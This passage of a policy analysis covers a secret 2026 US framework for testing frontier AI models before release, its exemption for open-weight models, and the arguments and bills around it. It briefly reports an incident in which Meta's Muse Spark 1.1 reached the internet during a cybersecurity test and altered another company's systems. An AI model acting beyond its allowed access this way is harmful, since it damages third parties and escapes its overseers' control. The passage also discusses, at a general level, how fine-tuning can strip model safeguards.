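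The August list of signatories also includes buyers such as the delivery company DoorDash, which told congressional investigators that it had deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Other signatories fit neither group. OpenAI and Google mainly sell access to closed models, and EleutherAI is a research organization with little to sell. Goodfire, which agreed in November to work inside OpenAI as an evaluator, also signed, so open-source advocates can't assume that every assessor is hostile to open weights.

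Nvidia has the largest stake on the open side. It sells AI chips, publishes open models and in September agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before officials presented their testing framework to companies, according to The Daily Signal. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia's staff also took part in the framework meetings. Nvidia had better access to the officials than most open-source developers did, but this doesn't prove that it won the exemption for open models.

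### A test with a secret threshold

Under the June executive order, the agencies that develop the classified hacking benchmark also set the level at which a system becomes a "covered frontier model" (DLA Piper, 2026). A developer can ask the government whether its model reaches that level and, if it does, can give agencies access for up to 30 days before release.

The order states that none of this is a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Developers can therefore decline to take part, and the order doesn't make release depend on passing. But refusing could be risky, since the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June and might do the same to a company that doesn't cooperate.

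Developers would struggle to dispute a result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that agencies will share assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and that the order sets no time limit for a response. The record is classified and the order doesn't define the standard, so a developer has little basis for arguing that its model isn't covered. For a closed laboratory, the immediate effect of a wrong decision is a month's review. If Congress later made the same process a condition of open release, a mistake could keep a model's weights private indefinitely, and the developer might never learn the reason.

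On 4 August, officials showed the framework to invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The officials did not plan to publish it and had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text.

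### Which open models are exempt

Since the framework is secret, no public primary source shows exactly how far the exemption goes. People briefed by officials give fairly consistent accounts. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), several of them say the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, which would exclude open models from any country. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites American media in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) for a narrower description in which American open-weight models are exempt and only closed American models are covered.

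The exemption therefore isn't limited to Chinese models, and American open-weight developers benefit from it. Chinese models also appear to be outside the framework, but the government has other ways of dealing with them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Officials had previously considered trade restrictions, a government warning against Chinese models, and making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches.

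People briefed on the framework also told Axios that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Taken literally, that clause would still allow officials to test them before release. On the day of the briefing, officials told companies that they might add open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached "frontier-level capabilities". The White House appears not to have publicly announced such a change since.

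The effect would depend on what "frontier-level" means. Suppose the best closed model solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks this year and the best open model solves 50%, and next year they solve 95% and 80%. A rule covering any model within 10 points of the best would miss the open model in both years, even though its second-year score would match the closed model's first-year score. A fixed threshold of 75% would cover the open model in the second year. Briefed sources said the August text didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", so companies couldn't tell which kind of rule they faced.

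### The case for exempting open models

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). A closed developer controls the model, its safeguards and its servers, so testers can examine the system that customers will use. After an open model is released, other people fine-tune it, compress it and connect it to new tools. Oktenli argues that a test of the original could be out of date within days and still give users false confidence.

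He also expects mandatory testing to turn into licensing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. He would rather encourage open-weight developers to publish capability tests that others can repeat, with a digital fingerprint of the exact model tested. Under his proposal, the government would concentrate on high-risk systems in use, because an agent with passwords and network access can do more damage than a model file in a repository.

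Oktenli's first argument is good against testing an open model's refusals, but weaker against testing its capabilities. OpenAI had dealt with part of the problem in 2025 by trying to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could before releasing the model. The results of such a test also become outdated as people find better tools and training methods, but they would stay useful for longer than a few days. Testing systems in use has the same weakness as Jeremy Howard's similar 2024 proposal, because criminals would not take part.

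Repeatable tests are the most useful part of the plan for advocates who distrust assessors. Anyone could download the model, confirm from the fingerprint that it is the one the developer tested, and rerun the tests. However, a mistake in the developer's favour might not be found until after release.

### The case for including them

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University takes the opposite view. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that a model's risks don't disappear when its developer makes a business decision to publish the weights. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after making the model available to customers. Under the exemption, the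 next version could escape a federal review simply because Meta planned to release its weights.

MacCarthy is less convincing on safeguards. One objection is that users can strip them from open models. He replies that fine-tuning and distillation can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. But the developer of a closed model can monitor customers' fine-tuning and cut off an account, and distillation creates a new model while leaving the original's safeguards in place. The case for including open models is stronger if testers assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what the model can do without them.

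Unlike Amodei and the letter's signatories, MacCarthy says what should happen when a model fails a test. Under his proposal, the government would ban the model, and companies such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to stop distributing or hosting it. He accepts that people outside American jurisdiction could still obtain the model and wants to work with China on that problem.

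How enforceable a ban would be depends largely on the model's size. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits per parameter. That fits on an ordinary external hard drive, so a ban would not stop people from copying it. Running the model is harder, because it would take 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to hold the weights in memory. Most people would have to rent that hardware, often from a company that an American ban could reach. Meta's Muse Glimmer runs on a single consumer graphics card, so a ban on a dangerous model of that size would be nearly unenforceable.

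MacCarthy would leave the judging to the administration's programme and, eventually, to a permanent one created by Congress with "adequate standards of public accountability". He doesn't describe a way to appeal. Once it owned Hugging Face, Nvidia would have to remove banned weights from the site while profiting from the chips people use to run them.

Other critics thought the exemption might backfire. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concluded that the administration seemed to fear a few dominant closed companies more than Chinese competition.

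### Releasing weights on a schedule

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggested a bargain in October. Closed laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once these passed independent risk evaluations. The public would get stronger American open models, and the laboratories could keep their newest models closed.

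This would give some laboratories a reason to want a bad result. A laboratory that signed up for the antitrust exemption and regretted the releases would benefit if an evaluator called its model too dangerous, whereas OpenAI needed a low risk score to release gpt-oss. If the laboratory could choose its evaluator, it might look for a harsh one. An advocate would therefore want someone else to choose the evaluator, and other developers or the public to be able to challenge a failing grade. The summary of the proposal covers neither point.

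Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the government should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Amodei also pointed to research on training methods that might make open models safer. If this work succeeds, assessors would have fewer models to block, but someone would still have to check that dangerous abilities don't return after fine-tuning.

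### Developments in Congress and the White House

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August as H.R. 10152 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, 2026). It passed a House subcommittee five days later and then needed a vote in the full Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and assess leading models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons. The department would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American open ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

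Publication would improve on the secret framework. But the Commerce Department would judge foreign models while promoting their American competitors, much as CAISI already does. As Evans's office describes it, the comparison with American models doesn't include safety. So if a Chinese model and an American one gave novices equal help with a biological weapon, the department could report the danger from the Chinese model alone.

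In November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees that had questioned DoorDash, urged the government to go further and ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. The ban would apply based on a model's origin, so Moonshot could not avoid it by passing a safety test. That month the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. It had not yet restricted the Chinese developers themselves, according to Hindustan Times.

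Testing arrangements for American companies remained voluntary. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Several of the companies publish open weights, so the auditors might review open models that the federal framework leaves out. Each company would hire its own auditor, as the largest developers will have to do in Illinois from 2028.
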